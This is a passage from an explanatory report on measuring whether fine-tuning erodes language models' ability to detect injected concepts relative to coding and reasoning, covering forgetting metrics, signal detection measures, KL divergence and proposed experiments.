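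Log-odds are only a rough correction, because an average hides differences between questions. Across 500 concepts, Gemma detected 38% of injections, but it detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. If the model solved every problem on a coding test 38% of the time, its average would be the same but would fall further under the same damage. A fair comparison therefore needs tests with similar averages and a similar spread of starting scores.

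### Counting questions lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues avoid one problem with averages by counting the questions that a model loses and gains. If *F* is the share lost (forgetting) and *BT* the share gained (backward transfer), the average score shows only the difference between them:

score before − score after = *F* − *BT*

If a model fine-tuned as a legal assistant drops from 80% to 70% on a coding test, it may have stopped solving 10% of the problems and gained none, or stopped solving 25% and gained 15%. For models specialised in coding, Harmon and colleagues found substantially more forgetting when they counted question by question than when they compared average scores.

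Multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from *k* options. There are then *k* − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so the share of lucky guesses is the error rate divided by *k* − 1. A question goes from right to wrong by chance when the model guesses correctly before training and answers incorrectly afterwards. The researchers estimate how often this happens and subtract it from *F*:

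chance forgetting = (1 − score before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − score after)

Harmon and colleagues give an example in which the score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. Before training, lucky guesses made up 20% / 3, or 6.7%, of the answers. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, and subtracting that from raw forgetting leaves 8%. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, gives the result as "about 6%", and the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same figure and formula. The 6% figure looks like an arithmetic slip in an illustration and is no reason to doubt results calculated with the formula.

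A more important weakness is that the formula assumes the model's error rate after training is the same on questions it previously guessed as on the whole test. If the model still doesn't know those answers, it will get three-quarters of them wrong on a four-option test. For example, a model that scores 80% on such a test knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. If it retakes the test with no training in between, the chance of guessing a question right and then wrong is 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all the questions appear forgotten. The formula subtracts only 1.3 percentage points, which leaves an estimate of 3.7% forgetting when the true figure is zero.

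Harmon and colleagues checked their results with another measure, which counts only questions on which two runs agree both before and after training. It correlated closely with the corrected figures and showed the same overall trends. For the unchanged model above, it would show about 1% forgetting. Repeated runs therefore protect better against guessing than the formula alone, but they require more computation.

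A low starting score also limits how much a model can lose. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options whenever it can't work out or recall the answer. A model that scores 80% then answers about 73% of the questions without guessing, while one that scores 40% answers only 20% that way. If each had to start guessing on another 8% of all the questions, the stronger model would lose about a ninth of the answers it gave without guessing, and the weaker model would lose two-fifths.

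### Sensitivity and willingness to report

Counting lost questions can mislead in an injection test, because a model also loses detections when it becomes more reluctant to claim them. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the *d*′ introduced earlier for refusal forecasts, here *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false positive rate). It measures the distance between the evidence with a signal and the evidence without one, in units of its spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

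criterion = −½ [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false positive rate)]

A positive criterion means that the observer is reluctant to report a signal.

Suppose refusal training cuts an assistant's detection rate from 60% to 20% and its false positive rate from 2% to 0.1%. Its *d*′ barely changes, from 2.31 to 2.25, but its criterion rises from 0.90 to 1.97. The assistant can tell injections from ordinary trials about as well as before, but it needs much stronger evidence before it reports one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares training methods by subtracting the false positive rate from the detection rate. That score would fall from 58 points to about 20, wrongly suggesting a severe loss of introspection.

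Accuracy can be misleading in the same way. In Gondil's tests of refusal forecasts, GPT-5.2 had a lower *d*′ than Llama 3.1 405B (2.40 versus 3.29) but was right more often (88.9% versus 80%). Llama had a strong tendency to predict refusal, with a criterion of −0.86, while GPT-5.2's criterion was 0.18.

### When there are no false positives

The formula for *d*′ fails when a model never reports an injection that didn't happen, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. A standard correction replaces the observed rate with (count + 0.5) / (trials + 1). Zero false positives then counts as a rate of about 0.5% in 100 trials and about 0.05% in 1,000. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

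The choice of 100 or 1,000 trials can change the conclusion. When the researchers behind *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The altered model's *d*′ was about 1.81. The ordinary model's *d*′ depends on how many control trials (trials without an injection) produced those zero false positives. The last column below shows how many injections the ordinary model would report if it lowered its threshold until it also had 7.3% false positives:

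| Control trials | *d*′, ordinary model | Change in *d*′ after removing refusal | Expected detection at 7.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | +1.35 | 16% |
| 100 | 1.34 | +0.46 | 46% |
| 500 | 1.85 | −0.05 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | −0.25 | 73% |

With 100 control trials, removing the refusal direction would seem to have improved Gemma's sensitivity, but with 500, it would seem to have changed only Gemma's willingness to answer yes. The rise in detection is real either way, but these rates alone don't establish which explanation is right. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five models, they ran 500 injection trials but only ten control trials for each combination of layer and strength.

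Repeating the same control prompts thousands of times wouldn't fully solve the problem. The prompts also need varied wording, because the false positive rate depends on them as well as on the model. The researchers calculated their zero false positive rate using questions that began with trial numbers from 1 to 10. They found that some other numbers led to false reports, and that "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim a thought about apples.

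### When *d*′ is misleading

*d*′ separates sensitivity from willingness only if the evidence has roughly the same bell-shaped spread with and without a signal. Large differences between concepts break this assumption. Suppose a model detects half of the concepts 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, which is also its false positive rate. The overall detection rate is 50% and *d*′ is 2.05. The model then becomes more cautious, and its false positive rate falls to 0.1%, but its sensitivity to each concept stays the same. It now detects the easy concepts 85% of the time and the others 0.1% of the time. The overall detection rate falls to 42%, but *d*′ rises to 2.90.

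Introspection would seem to have improved when the model had only become more cautious. Gemma's detection rates also clustered near the two extremes, so researchers should estimate sensitivity separately for each concept or group of similar concepts.

Detection rates near 100% cause a related problem. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish pairs of items they had imagined from pairs they had been shown. Every model recognised nearly all of the imagined pairs, so differences in *d*′ came entirely from false positives.

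These problems are smaller if researchers record the strength of the evidence as well as the answer. In their tests of whether models know what they know, Park and colleagues divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". In an injection test, researchers could use this ratio to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random injection trial has a higher ratio than a random control trial. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise AI-written text, converts the AUC into sensitivity:

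*d*′ = √2 × *z*(AUC)

An AUC of 0.5 gives a *d*′ of zero, and an AUC of 0.95 gives 2.33. This measure doesn't depend on the model's threshold, so a model that answers "no" on every trial can still have a high *d*′.

*Represented but misread* also checks whether the theory fits a model's judgments. The researchers changed the order of the two possible answers and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. If the theory fits, these changes should affect a model's willingness to give a particular answer but not its sensitivity. Researchers usually tell models in the injection prompt that half of the trials contain an injection, and they could vary that figure in the same way.

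### Loss curves against KL divergence

Measuring fragility also requires knowing the amount of training that caused the loss. Published models are hard to compare because training changed them by very different amounts. Harmon and colleagues calculated the size of the weight change relative to the original weights. It was 0.6% for s1.1, about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model.

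Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between published reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and those trained with supervised fine-tuning, although Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in a controlled comparison. The published models also differed in their starting points, data and amount of training, any of which could have hidden an effect of the training method.

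Plotting each capability's decline against KL divergence would make comparisons easier. Researchers would save copies of a model throughout fine-tuning, measure each copy's divergence from the original, and test it on every capability. They could then compare how far the model had diverged when each capability reached the same decline. If introspection lost half of its starting *d*′ at a divergence of 0.05 and coding lost half at 0.20, it would have taken four times as much divergence to halve coding's *d*′.

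The divergence has to be measured on prompts that aren't in the tests. If an assistant's probability of answering "yes" to the injection question fell from 40% to 4%, that change alone would produce a divergence of 0.64 on the question. Measuring divergence on the test would count the loss as part of the training that caused it. A fixed set of ordinary user requests would be better. It would also help to measure divergence separately on the new task, because legal training, for example, may change a model's answers about law far more than its other answers.

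KL divergence accounted for only part of the forgetting in earlier experiments with language models, so researchers should also report the number of training steps and the size of the weight change. If introspection is the most fragile capability on all three measures, the result doesn't depend on which measure they choose.

### Models and training for a direct comparison

Testing for special fragility, meaning that introspection is easier to damage than coding or reasoning, requires models with public weights, because researchers have to inject concepts into their activations. The models must also detect injections before fine-tuning. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B meet both conditions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Qwen detected more injections than Gemma, and neither model gave false positives on the standard prompt. OLMo-3.1-32B has better-documented training, but it detects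 so few injected concepts that fine-tuning could not lower its score on that test by much.

Researchers could train copies of each model on five datasets. The first three would be the legal answers, legal preference pairs and refusals suggested earlier for Gemma. The fourth would contain harmless answers matched to the refusals in length and style, to isolate the effect of learning to refuse. The fifth would combine the refusals with examples in which the assistant denies having internal states. Researchers would need to remove statements about internal states from the other four sets, so that only the fifth trains the model to deny them. They would train on several amounts of data from each set, from a few hundred examples to tens of thousands, and use either LoRA or full fine-tuning throughout.

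Another set of copies would receive random weight changes of increasing size instead of training. This would show how sharply scores on each test change in response to damage unrelated to law or refusals.

### Matching the tests

Coding, reasoning and introspection can all use questions with two choices. A model would decide which of two sentences contained an injection, which of two programs contained a bug, and which of two mathematical solutions contained an error. Random guessing would score 50% on all three, and a general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help. With the correct choice equally often in each position, and no strong preference for one position, accuracy converts directly into sensitivity:

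*d*′ = √2 × *z*(share correct)

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a *d*′ of 1. The researchers could set the injection strength so that the original model scored 76%, then choose pairs of programs and solutions with the same average accuracy and a similar spread of difficulty. They should choose the questions using one set of runs and measure the starting score in another. Otherwise, some questions would be chosen because of lucky guesses, and the score would fall on the next test even without fine-tuning.

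The two-choice tests can't replace the usual ones. A model that finds bugs may still fail to write a working program, and a model that can locate an injection may still say there wasn't one. Each copy should also write programs, solve problems and answer the open question about injected thoughts. For that question, researchers should report the AUC and the criterion as well as the detection rate.

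The experiment should also include a model known to be good at detecting injections, because a bad score from that model would probably mean the test is faulty. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) checked its procedure with a model trained for this task, which reached a *d*′ of 5.15 on directions it wasn't trained on. Perfect performance would give this value if the calculation limited rates to between 0.5% and 99.5%, so the model's true sensitivity may be higher.

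When a score falls after fine-tuning, recovery tests can show whether the training suppressed the ability. To test introspection, researchers could explain the mechanism in the prompt, remove the refusal direction or briefly retrain the model. They should give equivalent help with coding and reasoning, and give the original model the same help as a control.

### Trials, repeated runs and model families

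With 500 independent trials, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, one before training and one after, has a margin of about 6 points. Comparing the fall in introspection with the fall in coding involves two such differences, which raises the margin to about 9 points. Halving that margin would take 2,000 trials for each score.

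High starting scores make small losses harder to measure. With 500 trials before training and 500 after, the margin of error for the change is about 6 points, or 0.25 logits, when the starting score is 50%, so a loss of 0.5 logits would usually show up. When the starting score is 95%, the margin is less than 3 points but almost 0.6 logits, so the same loss could easily go unnoticed.

Repeated trials with one concept also provide less information than trials with different concepts. Suppose researchers run ten trials with each of 50 concepts, and results for the same concept have a correlation of 0.5. The 500 trials provide only as much information as about 90 independent ones, and the margin of error for the difference between two scores grows from 6 points to about 14. Testing the same concepts before and after training reduces this uncertainty, but using 500 concepts once each would be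 better still.

Experiments need more control trials than other trials because false positives are rare. If a model gives no false positives in 3,000 independent control trials, its underlying false positive rate is unlikely to exceed 0.1%. Control trials are also easier to prepare because they don't need concept vectors.

More test questions can't make up for too few training runs. Two runs on the same data can end with different losses, so each kind and amount of training needs several random seeds, perhaps five. Harmon and colleagues used at least three seeds for each dataset, but only to repeat the test on finished models. Generalising beyond one model requires several model families. *Represented but misread* bases its main statistical conclusions on families instead of individual answers, so testing one model thousands of times can't make a result look general.

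### Results for and against special fragility

Introspection would be especially fragile if it declined at a clearly lower KL divergence than coding and reasoning. The result would be convincing if it appeared in several model families, after both legal and refusal training, and in both the two-choice test and the AUC for open questions. Researchers should decide in advance how large the gap must be. For example, they could require that introspection lose half of its *d*′ at no more than half the divergence that coding and reasoning can withstand.

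Comparing fine-tuning with the random weight changes would help explain such a gap. If the random changes also damaged introspection first, its mechanism would be easy to disrupt in general. If they damaged all three capabilities equally, the cause would more likely be something specific to fine-tuning.

If the loss curves for introspection, coding and reasoning overlapped, that would be evidence against special fragility, provided the margins of error were small enough to rule out the gap chosen in advance. A lower detection rate with an unchanged AUC would also be evidence against it, because the model would have become less willing to report injections but no less sensitive to them. If introspection fell only in the copies trained to deny internal states, the training would have taught that decline directly.

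Another possible result is that introspection survives legal training and training on the matched harmless answers but declines after training on refusals. This would mean that refusal training damages introspection but fine-tuning in general does not. A law publisher could then add legal knowledge to a model without much risk to introspection, but would need to test introspection again after refusal training.

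## Why some capabilities would be lost before others

Loss curves would show the law publisher which capability declines first, but not the cause, which it needs to know to choose a remedy. If fine-tuning mainly undoes whatever a model learned last, every skill that came from post-training is at risk. If the loss depends on what the new examples reward, rewriting the examples may prevent it. There are at least six explanations, and they lead to different predictions about introspection.

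### Skills learned late revert first

Post-training adds skills to a pretrained model. If further fine-tuning pushes the model back towards its pretrained state, the capabilities that post-training improved most should decline the most.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, looked for this pattern in four assistants with 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained copies of each on either 5,000 invented news passages or 3,226 biomedical documents. The training was next-token prediction on plain text, as in pretraining. They then compared two differences on each of seven tests:

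gain from post-training = assistant's score − base model's score

loss from fine-tuning = assistant's score − fine-tuned copy's score

The table gives the gain followed by the loss, in percentage points, for three of the assistants after training on the news passages. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.7 / 17.1 | 23.5 / 14.9 | 23.5 / 10.0 |
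| Coding (HumanEval) | 26.8 / 8.5 | 22.6 / 9.2 | 28.7 / 9.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 15.9 / 6.2 | 22.4 / 25.4 | 52.8 / 7.8 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 5.3 / 3.1 | 0.8 / 4.6 | −12.7 / 7.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (Big-Bench Hard) | 4.6 / 1.6 | 4.2 / 1.4 | −9.2 / −6.5 |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 1.6 / −0.7 | 1.7 / −0.9 | 2.4 / 6.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | −1.8 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 1.9 | −3.0 / −1.1 |

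Gain and loss correlated at 0.98 in the Llama model, 0.83 in the larger Qwen2.5 model, 0.94 in the smaller one and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues summarise this as a correlation of about 0.9 and conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

Seven tests are too few to establish that. A correlation of 0.83 from seven points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.97, and a correlation of 0.56 has an interval of about −0.3 to 0.9. In the larger Qwen2.5 model, the tests fall into just two groups, three with gains of about 23 points and four with gains under 5, so any other difference between the groups could also explain the result. For example, the three tests with large gains require written answers in a form that a program can check, whereas GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice. GPQA also couldn't have shown much loss, because the assistants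 scored between 25% and 30% on it and guessing gives 25%. The Llama results are stronger evidence, because the three large losses follow the same order as the three large gains.

The pattern also depends on the training data. The published correlations come from the news passages. The same calculation on the published biomedical scores gives 0.12 for Llama, 0.71 for the larger Qwen2.5 model, 0.80 for the smaller one, and 0.19 for Qwen3-8B. Post-training had raised Llama's instruction-following score by 70 points, and the biomedical training, at a quarter of the learning rate, didn't lower it.

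Some scores also moved in ways that reversion can't explain. After fine-tuning, the larger Qwen2.5 model scored lower in mathematics than its base version (24.5% against 27.4%). Qwen3-8B had scored lower on MMLU-Pro than its base version, so reverting should have raised its score, but training on the news passages lowered it further. Both training sets were plain documents, which may have pulled the models towards pretrained behaviour in a way that legal questions with finished answers would not.

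*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) suggests that supervised fine-tuning could overwrite what reinforcement learning has taught because it changes the weights far more. The paper measured this difference in every layer. Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning first, and models get considerably worse when the order is reversed. The paper adds that the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. On this account, a skill learned late in training is fragile because it rests on small weight changes, not because it is recent.

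If fine-tuning does undo skills learned late in training, a model should lose the coding and mathematical ability that post-training added and keep the rest. Some introspective abilities should also last longer than others. OLMo learned to locate a disturbed sentence largely in pretraining, so that ability should survive, but it began to report injected concepts reliably only during preference optimization, so it should lose that ability early. A Gemma assistant that reverted to its earlier behavior would start reporting injections that hadn't happened, as its base model did.

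### The further a model moves, the more it forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by how far a fine-tuned model's outputs on the new task diverge from the original model's, measured as KL divergence. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with many settings, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, both in these models and in a robot-control model.

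The clearest evidence comes from a much smaller network. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and was then trained on the digits alone. If the digit was even, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many different sets of output probabilities were equally accurate. This is the experiment in which divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the activations for 52% to 55%.

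Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which set of correct labels would change the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the final model it produces, which a developer could also reach through supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a correct answer in one wording 30% of the time, and a correct answer in another wording 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so their probabilities grow in proportion, to 75% and 25%. The KL divergence between the new and original models, with the new model first in the formula, is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the model is instead trained on supervised examples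 that all use the rarer wording, it moves to 100% on that wording and the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both methods make the model always right in this example, but supervised training moves it much further from the original.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. When a Gemma model and a Qwen model were trained on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, the Gemma model forgot much more broadly. The smaller Qwen model's own answers were presumably closer to those solutions.

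Later studies have found the relationship less reliable. *Retaining by Doing* confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less, but it includes cases where higher divergence came with less forgetting. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights lost 14 points on other tasks at a divergence of 3.0 after training on its own correct answers to knowledge questions. After reinforcement learning on number puzzles, it lost less than 1 point at a divergence of 34.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared divergence with losses in instruction following and mathematics for two models. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, but each was based on only six trained copies.

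*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than one trained with supervised fine-tuning, despite a larger divergence. The reinforcement-learning model also kept 68% of the attention heads that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. The study only partly tests Shenfeld and colleagues' claim, because it measured divergence on the old tasks, used one small model, and started reinforcement learning from the supervised copy.

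Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute where to measure the divergence. They argue that forgetting depends on divergence on the old tasks, and that divergence on the new task is informative only when the old and new tasks are similar. They trained models that read both images and text on a series of recent tasks and found severe forgetting even with reinforcement learning. Penalising divergence on the current task didn't prevent it.

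Their argument also addresses a gap in the original claim. Within one training run, a model has a single divergence on the new task, so that number can't explain why coding falls while general knowledge holds. Divergence on old tasks can differ between capabilities, and Luo, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss:

change in average score ≤ *B* × √(*H* × *D* / 2)

*B* is the range of possible scores, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average divergence per token on the old task. If scores run from 0 to 1 and *D* is 0.0002, the average score can change by at most 3 percentage points when answers have 10 tokens, and by at most 32 points when they have 1,000. These are upper limits, and the actual change for long answers may be far smaller. Still, the formula suggests that fine-tuning could do more damage to writing a program than to giving a one-word report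 about an injected thought, unless it directly changes the probability of that one word.

### Long tasks compound small errors

Small errors add up over many steps, as in the earlier example of a ten-step program. If a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result, then

success rate = *p*ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step tasks, but only 67% if its accuracy per step falls to 98%. A slight, uniform decline could therefore appear as a large loss in coding and long mathematical solutions, and a small one on short questions. The publisher's customers would still experience the drop in coding as a real loss, even though fine-tuning had damaged nothing specific to coding.

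The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If a model with 98% accuracy per step corrects half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99% and its success rate returns to 82%. Fine-tuning that discourages checking, as training on empty reasoning blocks might, would therefore add errors and leave more of them uncorrected.

The evidence that compounding determines the order of losses is weak. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' results, MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story, improved slightly in three of the four models after training on the news passages. Llama's largest loss was in instruction following, which doesn't need a long chain of reasoning. A better test would sort coding problems by the number of steps in the original model's solutions. If compounding is the cause, the ratio of the fine-tuned model's success rate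 to the original model's should shrink steadily as the number of steps grows.

By this reasoning, introspection should be one of the last capabilities to decline, because a model can answer a question about an injected thought in one word. Errors compound a little under stricter scoring, which requires the model to both detect the injection and name the concept. If a model detects half of the injections and names the concept in 40% of those cases, it succeeds on 20% of trials. If both rates fall by a tenth, to 45% and 36%, its success rate falls by about a fifth, to about 16%.

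### Skills that training doesn't rehearse drift

Fine-tuning corrects declines in the skills that appear in its training examples, but not in other skills. Developers often mix coding and mathematics into their training data, as Thede and colleagues did with their legal examples. An ordinary collection of text can't include injection trials, because an injection changes the model's activations during the test.

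Sheikh provides the best evidence that rehearsal can protect a skill. The drilled copy, which had trained on repeated solutions, lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained copy during a fairly gentle round of instruction training. When 6.25% of each batch came from its old solutions, the difference shrank to 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Sheikh didn't test this in harsher training.

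Other results suggest that rehearsal is neither always enough nor always necessary. Thede and colleagues' general examples didn't prevent losses in mathematics and coding. Padmanabhan and colleagues included no science questions or story puzzles in the news training, yet MuSR scores mostly held steady. Uncorrected drift may also be slow, just as representations decayed slowly in the invented-grammar experiments by Luo, Lee and colleagues.

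Introspection further complicates this explanation. Training on ordinary preference pairs taught OLMo to report injected concepts, and pairs from any one of eight subject areas were enough. If those pairs could create the ability without mentioning it, they might also maintain it. The publisher's legal preference pairs could then act as rehearsal for introspection, while the supervised legal answers would not.

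Any training that doesn't rehearse introspection should eventually weaken it, even training on harmless legal answers. The model should get worse at both locating an altered sentence and reporting an injection, because the training data include neither task. Coding and reasoning should drift unless the training mixture contains enough of them.

### Training may reward the opposite of introspection

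An undated forum post, *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, argues that training may discourage introspection. A model learns to imitate text in both pretraining and fine-tuning. When a training example asks about the model's inner workings, the target answer is whatever language models in the corpus would say, and the person or model that wrote it had no access to the state of the model being trained. A model that consulted its own state would sometimes give a different answer from the target and have a higher loss, so it might learn never to introspect in response to a prompt, even if it could.

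Suppose the target answer to a question about an internal state is always "no". A model whose state leads it to say "yes" 40% of the time has an average loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, while a model that ignores its state and says "no" 99% of the time has a loss of 0.01. Training on these examples therefore pushes the first model to behave more like the second.

The post's main example is that models can't report how many tokens a sentence contains, although the author thinks they probably "know". A reply questions this example because training gives a model little reason to count tokens exactly. People are also unaware of the blind spot in their vision, so a capable mind can lack access to basic features of its own processing. The reply suggests looking for internal features that represent token counts, which could settle whether the model has the information.

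The paper also gives reasons why training might encourage introspection. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for noticing that it doesn't know an answer, because admitting this can score better than inventing one. Developers also train models to answer some questions about themselves correctly, and the effect of that training might generalise. These points apply best to reports of confidence, which can affect whether the final answer is right. They give less reason to expect training to reward reports of injected concepts.

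The argument has another weakness when applied to concept injection. Nobody injects concepts during ordinary fine-tuning, so "I don't detect an injected thought" is the correct answer whenever the question comes up. A model that always says "no" would incur the same loss as one that says "no" unless it detects something. These examples therefore don't reward the model for ignoring signs of an injection, or for continuing to use them. Training the model to deny having thoughts or internal states in general could do more harm, if it extends those denials to injections.

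The experiments on Gemma's refusal direction and on answers that affirm internal states suggest that post-training can suppress introspective reports. They are better evidence for this than the forum post, but they don't identify which training examples were responsible.

If training rewards denial, fine-tuning on refusals or explicit denials should reduce introspective reports, while fine-tuning on legal answers that never mention the model's inner workings should leave them intact. The model should say "no" too often and give few false positives, but it should still be able to locate an altered sentence. Most training should not cause this kind of loss in coding and reasoning, because the example answers are usually correct. Training on examples with empty reasoning blocks is an exception.

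### How the skill was taught affects how long it lasts

Two models can have the same score but differ in how well they withstand further training. Sheikh's experiment isolates one cause. The drilled copy was trained on fewer problems than the once-trained copy, and its solutions were repeated. Sheikh therefore trained a third copy on the drilled copy's problems, in the same order and just as often, but with a different correct solution each time. The table gives accuracy when Sheikh started each answer by opening the reasoning block. The last two columns show results at three times the learning rate.

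| Reasoning training | Before later training | One pass of everyday instructions | Short, harsh instruction training | Short, harsh training on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions, about 8 times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| More problems, each solution once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Few problems, new solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Repeating the texts caused the fragility, since the third copy was trained on just as few problems and lost almost nothing. A copy trained on each solution about three times also lost little. The effect had the same direction in every run of the experiment, but its size varied. In the harsh instruction training, the drilled copy's extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across sets of problems.

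The results also count against a simple version of the distance explanation. The drilled copy had moved further from the base model than the other two, mostly by putting more probability on choices that were already likely under the base model. To test whether this caused the fragility, Sheikh trained another copy on solutions sampled to be unusually typical of the base model, using each about once. This copy moved three-quarters as far as the drilled copy and was not fragile. Distance could still explain the difference if fragility begins at a threshold between the two.

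Huang and colleagues reported a large "safety tax", a loss of reasoning ability after safety training, in s1.1 and LIMO. Part of that loss may be due to how the models were first taught to reason. According to Sheikh, the s1 recipe goes over its small set of solutions 5 times, and LIMO goes over its set 15 times. If s1.1 followed the s1 recipe, its reasoning may have been fragile before safety training began. Giving the same safety training to two copies of one model, one taught with repeated passes over the solutions and the other with a single pass, would show how much the earlier teaching matters.

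The amount of pretraining may also affect how well capabilities survive fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and roughly matched one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

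To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models with more pretraining. So did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, whether the data were mathematics, code or general questions. Overtraining occurs when this growing sensitivity outweighs the benefit of more pretraining.

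The effect didn't appear in a model with 7 billion weights, even after training on 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 184 per weight, so it may be well short of the point where overtraining begins, if the ratio is a fair guide across sizes. Springer and colleagues measured losses in general language ability and on standard benchmarks, and their results give no reason to expect introspection to suffer more than coding.

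The teaching explanation supports opposing predictions for introspection. The preference training that produced the ability in OLMo used a single pass through 5,000 varied pairs, which is closer to how Sheikh's once-trained copy was taught than to how the drilled one was. But Sheikh also taught models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens, which the base model could hardly do. The harsh instruction training removed that skill from all three copies, regardless of how they had learned it. Introspection should therefore last if post-training only drew out an ability from pretraining, but be fragile if post-training created it.

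### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations disagree most clearly about which part of introspection fails, and after what training:

| Explanation | Reporting an injection | Locating an altered sentence | Coding and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late skills revert | falls early, with more false positives | holds | lose what post-training added |
| Distance moved | falls as the model moves, whatever the data | falls as the model moves | fall as the model moves |
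| Compounding errors | falls little | falls little | longest tasks fall most |
| No rehearsal | drifts after any training | drifts after any training | hold if the data include them |
| Opposed training | turns into denial after refusals or denials | holds | mostly hold |
| Way of teaching | depends on whether post-training created it | probably holds | fragile if drilled |

False positives are the easiest observation to collect. Suppose the legal assistant's introspection score falls after fine-tuning. If it now reports injections on trials without one, it is behaving like a base model, which is evidence for reversion. If it denies real injections and gives no false positives, opposed training is more likely. A general habit of caution could produce the same denials, so the publisher should also ask about things the assistant has no information about, as Fornasiere and colleagues did with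 their coin flips.

Testing sentence localization can distinguish reversion from a lack of rehearsal. Legal training could weaken reports of injections under either explanation, but only a lack of rehearsal implies that localization should weaken too. The test has to continue through a long training run, because slow drift might not show up in a short one.

Researchers could test whether distance or opposed training better explains the loss of introspection by comparing the two copies proposed earlier, one trained on refusals and the other on matched harmless answers, once both had moved equally far on ordinary prompts. Equal losses in introspection would favour distance, while a much larger loss in the copy trained on refusals would favour opposed training, especially if coding fell by the same amount in both.

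Researchers can directly test how the training method affects durability, because they already know how to train models to detect injections. They could train one copy of a model on 500 examples sixteen times each and another on 8,000 different examples once, choose versions with equal detection and false positive rates, and then train both on legal answers. If only the first copy lost the ability to detect injections, that would show that the durability of introspection depends on how the model was taught.

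## Training that preserves the capabilities most at risk

Researchers have tried giving a model more practice at capabilities that decline from disuse, and making smaller updates when capabilities decline because the model has changed too much. They have measured how these and several other methods affect coding, mathematics and instruction following, but none of the studies comparing the methods appears to have tested whether a model could still detect an injected concept. The law publisher can therefore use published results to choose a method that protects coding and reasoning, but has only indirect evidence about introspection.

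### Replaying old data

Replay mixes examples of earlier skills into the new training data. The extra examples take computing time, and developers often don't have the original training data because, as Prashant and colleagues point out, the pretraining data for most current models is partly or wholly private. The publisher could instead write its own programming problems, or record the original assistant's answers to ordinary requests before training begins.

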